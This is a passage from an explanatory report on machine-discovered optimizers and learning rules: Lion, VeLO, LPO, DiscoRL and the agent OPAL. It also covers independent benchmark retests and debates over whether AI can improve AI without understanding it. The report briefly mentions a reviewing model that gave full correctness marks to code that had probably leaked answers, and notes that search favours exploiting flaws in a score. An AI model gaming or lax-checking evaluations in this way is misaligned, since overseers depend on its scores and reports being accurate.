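change = −step size × erf(sinh(g) + weighted sum of tanh(each of the last 20 gradients))

The step size shrinks during training. The tanh function limits the influence of any one past gradient, and erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The formula therefore smoothly approximates the sign of a blend of current and past gradients. Lion, which program search found a year later, uses a similar rule.

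To test the method, Zheng and colleagues applied it to optimizers whose formulas they already knew. It recovered SGD exactly. For Adam, its formula reproduced only 89% of the variation in the updates and included terms that aren't in Adam. An unexpected term in a distilled formula may therefore come from the distillation rather than the network.

The simplest network was one of the easiest to distil into a formula. On a test task, the formula reached a loss of 0.09 and the network 0.08. For the most complex network, the formula's loss was 0.33 and the network's was 0.19, though both varied widely between runs. The simplest network received Adam-style averages as inputs, so it had less to compute and its formula had less to reproduce. After further tuning, that formula trained an image classifier to 95.40% accuracy, about the same as SGD's 95.31% with the best of 12 settings.

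### A formula from Learnt Policy Optimisation

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* gives the most complete translation of a network into a formula. The paper used evolution strategies to train Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), a network that replaces PPO's penalty on large policy changes. Like that penalty, the network depends on only the probability ratio r and the advantage A, so a single heat map could show how strongly the rule pushes an action's probability up or down for each combination of the two.

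Two patterns stood out. When a good action becomes more likely, LPO gradually reduces the push, and it largely ignores extreme advantages, which may be errors. When a bad action's probability falls below about 80% of its old value, LPO pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying the action occasionally. The researchers wrote a formula with both features:

If A ≥ 0: penalty = max(0, x − 2 tanh(x/2)), where x = (r − 1) × A

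If A < 0: penalty = max(0, y − 0.6 tanh(y/0.6)), where y = A × log r

This formula is easy to check by hand. Once an action is twice as likely as before, the remaining push is 0.79 for an advantage of 1, but only 0.13 for an advantage of 5. An action with an advantage of −1 becomes less likely until it reaches about 56% of its old probability, and below that the formula pushes it back up. For an advantage of −2, the turning point is about 70%, whereas PPO stops pushing at 80% without reversing.

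The researchers had trained LPO only on the simulated robot Ant. The formula matched the network on a range of simulated robots and beat PPO on most of them, even with settings chosen for PPO. The heat map also showed sharp spikes near r = 1. Adding these spikes to the formula didn't improve it, so the researchers suspect the spikes are by-products of the network's design.

The formula is readable and much of its behaviour is predictable, but the explanation for why it works is less complete. The researchers built LPO within Mirror Learning, a framework that guarantees in theory that each update improves the policy. PPO fits the same framework, so the guarantee can't explain why LPO is better than PPO. A more likely reason is that agents trained with LPO or the formula kept their choices more varied and so explored more. The researchers measured this but didn't test whether it caused the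 higher scores.

### Readable code can still be opaque

One objection to program search is that evolved code may be readable without making much sense. Before people simplified it, Lion's program contained functions it didn't need, such as the arcsine, and an unexplained weight-decay constant of 0.4602. Marfinetz's evolved optimizer averages squared gradients over roughly the last 16 steps, whereas Adam uses about 1,000. It also leaves out Adam's correction for averages that start at zero. Marfinetz suggests that the optimizer's warm-up schedule makes the correction unnecessary, but this explanation came after the fact.

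Removing the lines of a short program one at a time is a good way to find out which parts matter. This method reduced Lion to six lines, and it showed that the volatility mechanism in VAD-CFR was useful mainly on the games used in the search. But it doesn't show why a part matters, and it can miss effects that depend on a combination of lines. A 12-line program has 66 pairs of lines, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped only when made together. Long programs are even harder to understand, especially when a language model writes them. In CliffSearch, the reviewing model gave full marks for correctness to code that had probably leaked the answers.

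Researchers can also experiment on a network by disturbing its inputs or outputs, as they did with DiscoRL's predictions. But its individual weights rarely have a separate purpose, so removing them one by one would reveal much less. The main discoveries differ roughly as follows:

| Discovery | Readable? | Predictable? | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Yes, after simplification | Largely | Partly: people know what it minimizes |
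| AutoML-Zero's best program | Yes, with effort | Partly | Partly: its techniques resemble known ones |
| DiscoPOP | Yes | Poorly outside the β used in the search | No, only conjectures about its hump |
| Formula based on LPO | Yes | Largely | Partly: it probably encourages exploration |
| Small learned optimizers | No | Partly, after study | Partly: they use mostly familiar techniques |
| DiscoRL | No | Mainly by testing | Partly: its predictions anticipate important events |
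| VeLO | No | Mainly by testing | Hardly: it has learned a schedule |

DiscoPOP shows that the behavior of a short formula can be harder to predict than its length suggests. A neural network with few inputs, such as LPO, can be simple enough to plot in full.

### Understanding the rule and understanding the model

Understanding an optimizer completely doesn't mean understanding the models it trains. Lion can be written in six lines, but it can train a language model with 7.5 billion weights, and reading those lines doesn't show what the weights represent.

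The choice of optimizer affects what a model learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have paid too much attention to speed. A large network has many solutions with similar losses, and different optimizers can lead to different ones.

Experiments with small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits illustrate this. In one, a network learned three scrambled versions of the images in turn. SGD, AdamW and Shampoo were tuned separately and started from the same weights. Shampoo is an optimizer that takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, and the network trained with it retained the most accuracy on the earlier versions. In another experiment, a network was trained on the digits two at a time. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while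 Shampoo preserved some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

Pascanu and colleagues also describe a rule designed to learn more slowly. It multiplies each update by a power of the weight's size, so weights near zero hardly move. Many stay there, and people can later delete them with little effect. The researchers concede that rewriting the model's weights in another form could achieve the same thing, but they argue that changing the optimizer is sometimes easier, especially when someone is fine-tuning an existing model whose design they can't change.

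Ruan and colleagues provide evidence from larger models. They trained image classifiers with Muon, Adam and SGD, and language models of up to 354 million parameters with Muon and Adam, using the same training budget and tuning procedure for each optimizer. Models trained with Muon were more robust to corrupted images and text and adapted better to new tasks. In a simplified classification problem, they proved that Muon separates the categories by a wider margin than Adam, even at the same loss.

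These effects are still hard to predict for a new optimizer. Both papers measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a model's internal representations use. Pascanu and colleagues found that Shampoo lowered it and associate this with less forgetting, while Ruan and colleagues found that Muon raised it and associate this with better adaptation to new tasks. Shampoo and Muon both work on whole weight matrices, so similar designs don't guarantee similar effects, although the two papers also used very different models and tasks.

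*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained models on data in which either of two features could reveal the right answer. Models trained with Muon came to rely on different features from those trained with ordinary gradient descent, even when the data were identical. Neither optimizer was consistently better at avoiding misleading features, because the result also depended on the properties of the data.

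A search that scores only loss or accuracy can't select for such differences, so people have to test for them separately. The Lion team ran some of these tests after its search. On three sets of unusual images, the large image model BASIC-L scored 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points higher when trained with Lion than with Adafactor. These gains were less than half of its gain on ImageNet.

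## Which discoveries still work on larger models and new tasks?

A search may select a rule because it suits the proxy task's length, batch size or data, and such a rule loses its advantage on a different job. The people who discover a rule usually choose the test jobs and tune both the rule and its competitors, so their results are only partial evidence of transfer. Other researchers have since retested Lion, VeLO and several human-designed optimizers.

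### How a badly tuned baseline creates a false gain

Comparing a new update rule with an old one is misleading if the old rule is poorly tuned. In the one-weight model, SGD takes ten steps to bring the loss below 0.05 with a learning rate of 0.1, but only five with a learning rate of 0.2. Someone who presented the second version as a new rule and compared it with the first could report a twofold speedup, although both use the same update rule.

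Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many papers on new optimizers for language models had copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Its peak learning rate of 0.0006 is far too low for a model with 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is the speedup over AdamW that several papers had claimed for their new optimizers. In their tests on a 130-million-parameter model, the best learning rate for AdamW was 0.008, about 13 times higher than the GPT-3 value.

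Comparing Lion and AdamW at the same settings isn't fair. At AdamW's best learning rate of 0.008, Lion failed to train the model at all. Lion did best with a learning rate of about 0.001 to 0.002 and a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with a weight decay of 0.1 for AdamW.

An unfair comparison is harder to spot when the baseline has been tuned. Sophia is a hand-designed optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss. Its designers tuned AdamW's learning rate before claiming a twofold speedup, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters. Three of the four researchers on this benchmark had helped design Sophia, so they had no obvious reason to want that result.

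Comparing optimizers partway through a run can also give the wrong ranking. Most recipes lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as it falls. A search that stops its runs early to save computation can therefore select the wrong optimizer.

### Lion against a tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers with the same procedure. They started from each optimizer's published settings and changed one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. The amount of data ranged from about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard estimate of the best ratio of data to model size for a fixed amount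 of computation, to eight times that.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | AdamW's loss | Lion's loss | Muon's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 20 | 3.529 | 3.552 | 3.464 |
| 130 million | 160 | 3.262 | 3.252 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 20 | 3.264 | 3.268 | 3.224 |
| 300 million | 160 | 3.043 | 3.046 | 3.032 |
| 520 million | 20 | 3.110 | 3.108 | 3.073 |
| 520 million | 160 | 2.913 | 2.915 | 2.900 |

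Lion did worse than AdamW in nine of the twelve combinations, better in two and the same in one. Eight of the gaps are smaller than 0.0064, and the researchers treated settings within that margin as equally good, so the two optimizers roughly tied. Lion needed at most 5% more data than AdamW.

The researchers also report that Lion's disadvantage grows with model size, but their losses support this only for some run lengths. With 160 tokens per parameter, Lion's loss went from 0.010 better on the smallest model to 0.002 worse on the largest. With 20 tokens per parameter, it went from 0.023 worse to 0.002 better. Chen and colleagues had likewise seen no difference in text prediction on their largest text collection, so the retest matches the weakest of Lion's original results.

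Lion's formula transferred better than its constants. The published version keeps 0.99 of its stored average at each step, one of only two Lion settings that needed retuning as the scale changed. On the smallest job, the best value was around 0.9 to 0.95, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 increased the loss from 3.552 to 3.630. With twice as much data, 0.98 was slightly better than 0.95. A higher value averages over more steps, which helps only when the run is long enough, so a search that uses runs of one length will tend to find a constant that suits that length.

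Lion did much worse in a second benchmark, *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which compared 24 optimizers on language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The benchmark measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

| Parameters | AdamW | Lion | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 30.08 | 35.94 | 28.26 |
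| 130 million | 23.18 | 25.56 | 21.81 |
| 350 million | 17.78 | 19.30 | 16.60 |
| 1 billion | 14.48 | 17.02 | 13.72 |

Lion's perplexity was 19% higher than AdamW's on the smallest model, 9% higher at 350 million parameters, and 18% higher at 1 billion. In the other benchmark, Lion's worst result, converted to perplexity, was about 2% higher than AdamW's.

Unlike Wen and colleagues, the OmniOpt team switched off weight decay and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of the gradient) for every optimizer, to compare the core update rules. Lion relies on weight decay to limit the size of the weights, but when Wen and colleagues removed it from their smallest job, the loss rose about as much for Lion (0.018) as for AdamW (0.016). Removing clipping raised the loss by 0.007 and 0.005, respectively. Unless these effects are much larger in longer runs, most of Lion's shortfall in OmniOpt must come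 from something else, perhaps less thorough tuning.

Lion kept its practical advantages in both benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, Li and colleagues measured 2.5 gigabytes of optimizer memory for Lion and 5.0 for AdamW, and update times of 12 and 19 milliseconds. Lion saves memory because it stores one number per weight instead of AdamW's two, so the choice of proxy couldn't have exaggerated the saving. For language models, then, Lion at best trains as well as AdamW with half the optimizer memory. These results don't cover the large image models on which Lion had originally done best.

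### Muon's advantage depends on the test

The benchmarks also show how the choice of proxy would affect a search that had Muon among its candidates. Wen and colleagues estimated how much data AdamW would need to match each optimizer's loss. On the smallest model, AdamW would need up to 1.4 times as much data as the fastest optimizers, all of which, including Muon, treat weights as matrices. At 1.2 billion parameters, it would need only 1.1 times as much, and the lower loss no longer led to better results on other tests. Averaged over ten question-answering and language tasks, Muon scored 66.98 and AdamW 67.15.

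The researchers then fitted formulas to the losses of AdamW and Muon. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the formulas predict that Muon's loss will be about 0.002 higher. That gap is smaller than the formulas' typical error of 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon, so we can't conclude from this extrapolation which would have the lower loss. In OmniOpt, Muon's lead in perplexity shrank only from 6% on the smallest model to 5% on the largest, although AdamW ran without weight decay.

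The best optimizer also depends on the amount of training data. Muon had the lowest loss with 20 tokens per parameter, but at 160 or more, two other matrix-based optimizers, SOAP and Kron, tended to reach a lower loss. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to save on running costs, so a search with short runs would choose the wrong optimizer for those models.

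Batch size may explain why two benchmarks rank Muon and Mars differently. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that AdEMAMix and Mars, which both reduce gradient noise, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars. Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in their most heavily tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favours methods that reduce noise. Pagliardini also helped design AdEMAMix, so familiarity with its settings could have improved its results.

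Sequence length can also reverse a ranking. In OmniOpt, APOLLO did best at 1 billion parameters, but the models in that test read only 256 tokens at a time. APOLLO saves memory by heavily compressing the optimizer's stored averages. When Li and colleagues moved on to sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, heavily compressed optimizers did much worse, while matrix-based optimizers transferred most reliably. Zhang and colleagues also singled out Muon for working well across image and language models and tolerating a wide range of learning rates.

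### VeLO outside its designers' tests

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues independently tested VeLO on a benchmark suite from MLCommons, the industry group behind AlgoPerf. They found that VeLO was no faster than competing optimizers at lowering the training loss and didn't reliably find better solutions.

They also disputed that VeLO needs no tuning. The network takes the fraction of training completed as an input, so the user has to set the number of steps in advance, and the result depends on that choice. Someone who doesn't know the best length for a run has to search for it, much as they would for a learning rate.

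These results probably disagree with the designers' own because the designers tested on small tasks, like most of those used to meta-train VeLO. The variety of those meta-training tasks evidently did not make up for their small size.

VeLO's successors, which took much less compute to train, have not yet had a comparable audit. The closest is a comparison by Choi and colleagues, who had a competing optimizer. Among black-box rules, DiscoRL has the best record on new tasks, but its designers ran those tests themselves.

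### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Tests on a proxy can also miss a good algorithm. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period on small models, and these accounted for a factor of less than 10 (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

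Much of the missing progress came from improvements that grow with scale. The most important was the move from LSTMs to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. As Gundlach and colleagues increased computation, the transformers' loss fell faster than the LSTMs', so the transformers' advantage grew. They extended such trends to the largest training runs and accounted for a factor of 6,930, most of it from this change. They saw little change with scale in the benefits of many other innovations.

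Suppose a new method matches the old one at some amount of computation C, and its efficiency relative to the old method grows as the 0.2 power of the computation used. On a run a thousand times larger than C, the new method needs only a quarter as much computation as the old one for the same result. On a proxy a thousand times smaller than C, it needs four times as much, so any sensible search would discard it.

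If a training method does poorly on the small task but well on larger models, meta-gradients would lead away from it, because they follow the slope of performance on the small task. Program search would give it a low score and delete it. Staged selection, as in the search for Lion, can reject candidates that fail on bigger tasks but can't recover those that failed on the smallest one. A search could compare candidates at several sizes and reward those that improve fastest as size increases, but this multiplies the compute needed to score each candidate, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one when extended to a model thousands of times bigger.

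The strongest evidence for gains that grow with model size concerns an architecture, rather than an update rule. By contrast, Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank as models grew in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues. We don't know how many good update rules, if any, look bad on small models, because the searches that might have found them would have discarded them.

Improvements found on a small model sometimes carry over to a larger one, as those found by Karpathy's autoresearch agent did to a model twice as deep. But the gap between most proxies and the largest language models is much bigger than a doubling of depth.

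### Changing the optimizer during the run

Another way to handle poor transfer is to drop the fixed rule and adjust the optimizer during each training run. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave this task to an agent running Claude Opus 5.5. Their system, OPAL, monitors training and rewrites the optimizer's source code as it goes, with a separate rule for each group of weights if necessary. VeLO also adapts during training, but an outer loop trained it to do so. OPAL carries nothing over from earlier runs and relies on the language model's existing knowledge.

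The first tests used the GPT model from the optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun, where contestants tune their recipes for English web text and a batch of 524,288 tokens. Bai and colleagues created four new tasks by training the same model on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz, or by cutting the batch to a quarter of its size. They took five recipes from the leaderboard, including versions of AdamW, Shampoo and Muon, and adjusted them as a user naturally would. OPAL started from the tuned Muon recipe and matched or beat the best of the five on each task.

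OPAL's figures for Chinese and Thai are averages of three runs, but its other figures are not averaged across runs, so chance could have affected them. The scoring also favoured OPAL over four of the five recipes. For OPAL and one leaderboard recipe, the researchers tested a moving average of the weights from the last part of training, while for the other four they tested only the final weights. Averaging the weights tends to reduce the noise left at the end of a run, so some of OPAL's lead over those four may come from this averaging rather than from rewriting the optimizer.

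The most informative test used Goldfish, a project that trained small language models for 350 languages with one standard recipe. Bai and colleagues trained the Amharic model in four ways and measured how many bits each version needed to encode each sentence of new text (lower is better).

| Recipe | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Goldfish's standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
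| Standard recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that tuned recipe | 80.73 |

OPAL clearly improved on the standard recipe in a single run, but a fixed recipe with a better learning rate did even better. Tuning the learning rate alone accounts for 94% of the total improvement from the first row to the last. The standard recipe was a weak baseline for Amharic, and OPAL mostly made up for that recipe's bad learning rate. When OPAL started from the tuned recipe, it gained only another 0.2%, which would need repeated runs to confirm.

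The sweep trained the model several times, though, while OPAL trained it once. The researchers have in mind someone with a new dataset or architecture and enough computing power for one serious attempt. For that person, nearly matching a tuned recipe is valuable even if tuning would have been slightly better.

OPAL also improved two image generators. On one of them, LightningDiT-XL/1, whose official recipe uses AdamW, the distance between generated and real images fell from 2.18 to 1.83. Bai and colleagues note that researchers in this field don't usually tune optimizer settings, so a comparison with a simple learning-rate sweep would help here too.

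An update rule adapted during a training run never has to work outside that run, but OPAL's starting recipe and its language model's judgement still have to transfer. People or other agents developed the recipe for an earlier job, and the judgement comes from what the model learned about training other networks. If the architecture is truly unfamiliar, that judgement could mislead OPAL as badly as an old recipe would.

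An agent in a single run also can't find out what would have happened had it chosen differently. If it judges its edits by the next few hundred steps, it could suffer from the same short-horizon bias as truncated meta-gradients and cut the learning rate too early. A sweep avoids this problem by finishing every run. Sweeps are hardest to afford for the largest training jobs, but a bad edit would also waste the most money there. The language models in these tests were small.

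doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a network's internal state during training, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture in response. The more the agent is allowed to change, the harder it is to tell which change produced an improvement, because each run happens only once.

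### What people use

AdamW is still the standard for language models, and its most successful challenger, Muon, is also a human design. Developers of large models have generally been reluctant to adopt new optimizers, but Wen and colleagues name one notable exception, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon. The official recipe for one of the two image generators that OPAL improved also uses a Muon variant.

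| Algorithm | Origin | Performance beyond the original tests | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | People | Remains competitive at every scale when well tuned | Most language-model training |
| Muon | People | Faster than AdamW, but by less on larger models | Kimi K2, some image generators, speedrun recipes |
| Lion | Random mutation and selection | At best level with AdamW on language, with half the optimizer memory | Google's model for search ads |
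| VeLO | Evolution strategies | No faster than its rivals in an independent audit | Mainly research |
| DiscoRL | Meta-gradients | Good on new games, in its designers' tests | Mainly research |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix tiling | Language-model proposals | Good on matrix shapes held back from the search | Gemini's training |

Adoption is only a rough guide to quality. A company that spends millions on one training run has good reason to keep an optimizer whose failures its engineers know how to fix, even if another might be 10% faster. New optimizers also need code that runs efficiently across many processors. In OmniOpt, Muon's update took 379 milliseconds at 1 billion parameters, about twenty times as long as AdamW's. But Wen and colleagues cite work showing that a good implementation of such methods adds less than 10% to the time for a whole training step. Machine-discovered rules face the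 same obstacles, usually without a community that understands them well enough to write that code.

Even Muon had to be modified for the largest models. Moonshot's version for Kimi K2, called MuonClip, rescales some of the attention weights when the values they produce grow too large. These large values had made training unstable at that scale.

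## Do these results show that AI can improve AI without understanding it?

The complexity brake comes from an argument about human brains. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 machines would be improving too fast for people to foresee what came next. Paul Allen was a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves was a colleague. Their reasoning has four steps:

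1. Faster computers are not enough. Machines that outdo people also need much better software.
2. To write that software, people first need a scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Each advance in that understanding reveals more complexity, which makes the next advance harder. This is the complexity brake.
4. Understanding will therefore not speed up as computer chips have, and neither will the software that depends on it.

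AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) says the second step might be avoided by copying a brain or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected neither by 2045, and they thought even copying a brain would require understanding it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their analogy that nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy without knowing how the parts work together.

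Within days, Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can already model and simulate systems they don't understand, given good enough scans. Machine search supports a more general version of this reply. An outer loop needs only candidates that differ and a score that ranks them, so it can keep an improvement that nobody can explain. Natural selection produced human brains this way, but it took hundreds of millions of years, so this precedent shows that selection can work but leaves open how much computation it would take.

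### The four steps against the record

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic. The company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

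The evidence so far is against the second step. Engineers built today's language models without a scientific theory of human cognition. They chose an architecture and a training procedure, and training produced abilities that nobody had programmed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found that the best public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, at least when the tasks have checkable answers.

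Discovered training algorithms are smaller counterexamples. Google was using Lion before anyone knew what mathematical problem it solved, and nobody yet has a formula for DiscoRL's rule. A defender of Allen and Greaves can answer that a better optimizer is not a mind, and that the people who set up these searches understood a good deal about optimization. Both points are true, but they reduce the second step to the claim that somebody must understand something, which is a much weaker brake on progress.

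The evidence on the third step is mixed. LPG's free predictions were mostly familiar value estimates, while those of its stronger successor, DiscoRL, have no such simple interpretation. Researchers could identify many of the techniques inside small learned optimizers but hardly any inside VeLO. In both cases the more powerful rule was harder to understand, as one would expect from the complexity brake. By contrast, the theory that people worked out for Lion later helped to explain Muon, so understanding one algorithm made another easier to understand.

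The last step holds only if performance depends on understanding. If scores can rise before anyone can explain why, progress doesn't have to wait for explanations, though it may be slower without them. Engineers who know why a change works can predict where else it will work instead of having to run another test. The independent tests of Lion on language models and of VeLO on new tasks were both disappointing, and nobody could have ruled that out from the original scores.

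### Whose understanding does a search use?

Sceptics can also object that most of these searches relied on some understanding. A language model learned to code by training on text written by people who understood what they were doing. When it adds row scaling to Muon or blends two known losses, it draws on a compressed form of that understanding, so its success is poor evidence that AI can be improved without understanding.

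Proponents can reply that knowing the ingredients doesn't mean understanding the result. GPT-4 blended two known losses into DiscoPOP, but the researchers can still only guess why the hump in the blended loss might help. Kimi K3 likewise kept the less exact version of Muon's polynomial because it trained better, without an explanation for the improvement.

At other times agents clearly do understand what they are changing. Kimi K3 used ordinary scientific reasoning to find and fix the bug in its version of SOAP. Such cases suggest instead that AI might improve AI without *people* understanding the changes. The complexity brake could still apply, because the next thing to understand might be harder for machines too, but machines might also learn faster than people.

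Blind mutation comes closest to doing without understanding, but the computing power it needs grows very quickly as programs get longer. In the earlier example, where each extra line multiplied the number of possible programs by 3,645, a thousand times more computing power would not be enough to search exhaustively through programs even one line longer. Evolution is much more efficient than exhaustive search, but the search that found Lion still had to start from AdamW. People might have to supply such a starting point only once, since each search can begin from the winner of the last. The Lion search included such a restart, but nobody has shown that a long chain of restarts keeps producing optimizers that work at scale.

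Meta-gradients avoid the explosion, but only within a human-designed structure. For example, differentiation could not have given DiscoRL's meta-network a new kind of input. Still, the structure was broad enough to contain a better rule for Atari than any people had published. Its designers could find that rule without knowing what a good one would look like, though they had to understand what a learning rule needs.

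All these methods need a trustworthy score, because selection favours any change that exploits a flaw in it.

### The arithmetic of repeated gains

Whether search could drive rapid progress depends less on any single discovery than on how often it can repeat its success. If each round of search saves a fraction s of the cost of training, the cost after n rounds is

original cost × (1 − s)^n

AlphaEvolve's faster matrix code cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If each round of improvement saved 1%, training time would halve after 69 rounds. Karpathy's autoresearch agent cut training time by 11% on a much smaller model, and at that rate it would halve after six rounds.

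Both figures come from a single round, so they don't establish that either rate would continue. By contrast, the series of human records on the main nanoGPT speedrun cut training time 31-fold in 77 steps. That is an average of about 4.4% per record, which halves the time roughly every 15 or 16 records. Repeated small gains can evidently add up to a large one, at least when many contestants bring in ideas from elsewhere.

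Now suppose the easiest improvements come first, so each round saves only nine tenths as much as the one before. If the first round saves 11%, the second saves 9.9%, the third saves 8.9%, and so on.

| First saving | Rounds to halve the cost if savings stay constant | If each saving is a tenth smaller than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | The cost never falls below about 90% of the original |
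| 11% | 6 | The cost halves after 9 rounds but never falls below about 32% |

A series of 1% gains that shrinks this way adds up to less than a single 11% gain. Alternatively, the savings could stay the same size but take more and more work to find. If each round takes 10% more work than the last, six rounds take about 8 times as much work as the first round, but 69 rounds take about 7,200 times as much.

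However, an improvement in training can speed up the search for the next one. If an 11% saving applies to the search's own experiments, each experiment in the next round uses 0.89 times as much compute. If the next round needs 5% more experiments, its total compute is 0.89 × 1.05, or about 0.93 times that of the round before. If it needs 20% more, the factor is 1.07. Total compute therefore falls from one round to the next only if the number of experiments grows by less than about 12% (1/0.89 ≈ 1.12). For a 1% saving, the limit is only about 1%.

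Some improvements help later searches only indirectly. AlphaEvolve's matrix code shortened Gemini's training by 1%, but it didn't reduce the compute needed to test the next piece of matrix code by the same amount. Later searches could benefit only if Gemini itself became better or cheaper.

### The condition for accelerating progress

Eth and Davidson make the same comparison for AI research as a whole in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They imagine AI systems that can do every part of AI research, from forming hypotheses to training the next model, while the number of chips stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. Diminishing returns counteract this feedback, because the remaining improvements get harder to find.

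The balance depends on a number called r, the returns to research. As *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, r is 1 if doubling the research input doubles the efficiency of the software, and 2 if it quadruples it. In a simple version of the model:

- With r = 2, twice the research effort makes the software four times as efficient. The same chips can then do four times as much research, and progress speeds up.
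- With r = 0.5, twice the effort makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient. The extra research capacity doesn't make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows down.

The break-even point in the arithmetic above corresponds to r = 1. Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved in several areas of computing with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. In that case, the first AI systems able to automate all of AI research might produce far better ones within months.

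This condition depends on how much effort the next improvement takes, whether it comes from a theory or from a million trials, so it doesn't require understanding. In these terms, the complexity brake is the claim that r is below 1, or will fall below it once the easy improvements run out. Search without understanding doesn't refute that claim, and it could even lower r, because finding one improvement without knowing why it works gives little guidance on where to look for the next.

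Estimates of r are uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree because they have had to use flawed data and models, and calls for experiments to settle the question. One known bias comes from innovations that help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this bias with an invented example. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But r is supposed to describe a scenario in which the number of chips is fixed, and with only the original 10²⁵ operations, the new algorithms might be just 2.5 times as efficient.

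On those numbers, the growth rate of efficiency, and with it r, would fall by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which is below the threshold. But Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time. Companies could check this by publishing how their new algorithms perform at the old scale.

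### What an improvement costs people and agents

In July 2026, METR directly compared the returns to human and machine research. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better below that budget, and the person does better above it.

To estimate what people achieve on the main track of the nanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contestants and had a language model judge the work behind each record. Since early 2025, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost hardly changed while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The contestants said good ideas had become scarcer but their own tools and intuition had improved.

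Steady returns like these would strongly favour acceleration, because each 1% gain would be no harder than the last. But they cover only one doubling of speed, and METR doubts they would hold over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out the work behind the published papers that contestants borrowed from. Improvements that contestants invented took about eight times as much effort per 1% as those they imported unchanged, so progress could take much more effort if outside ideas ran out.

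Over five days, METR then had six models try to improve the record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per model on fees and computing.

| Model | Improvement confirmed by repeated runs | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |

The remaining two models had horizons of at least $600. By comparison, METR estimates that the human labour behind the speedrun was worth about $250,000 in total. It concluded that autonomous agents had not yet had much effect on the speedrun's progress.

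The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if a person could find a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if that improvement cost $10,000. METR tested agents working alone, so its figures don't measure what a person could achieve with an agent's help.

Newer models may have much longer horizons. METR's agents made most of their progress early and then slowed down, while in Prime Intellect's August study Claude Fable 5 made about half of its improvement after the first day and kept going for more than a week. The two studies used different tracks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The idea of a horizon depends on agents running out of improvements sooner than people do. If that stopped being true across AI research, people would not be the better choice at any budget, and the research would count as automated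 under many definitions.

### Would experiments hold AI back?

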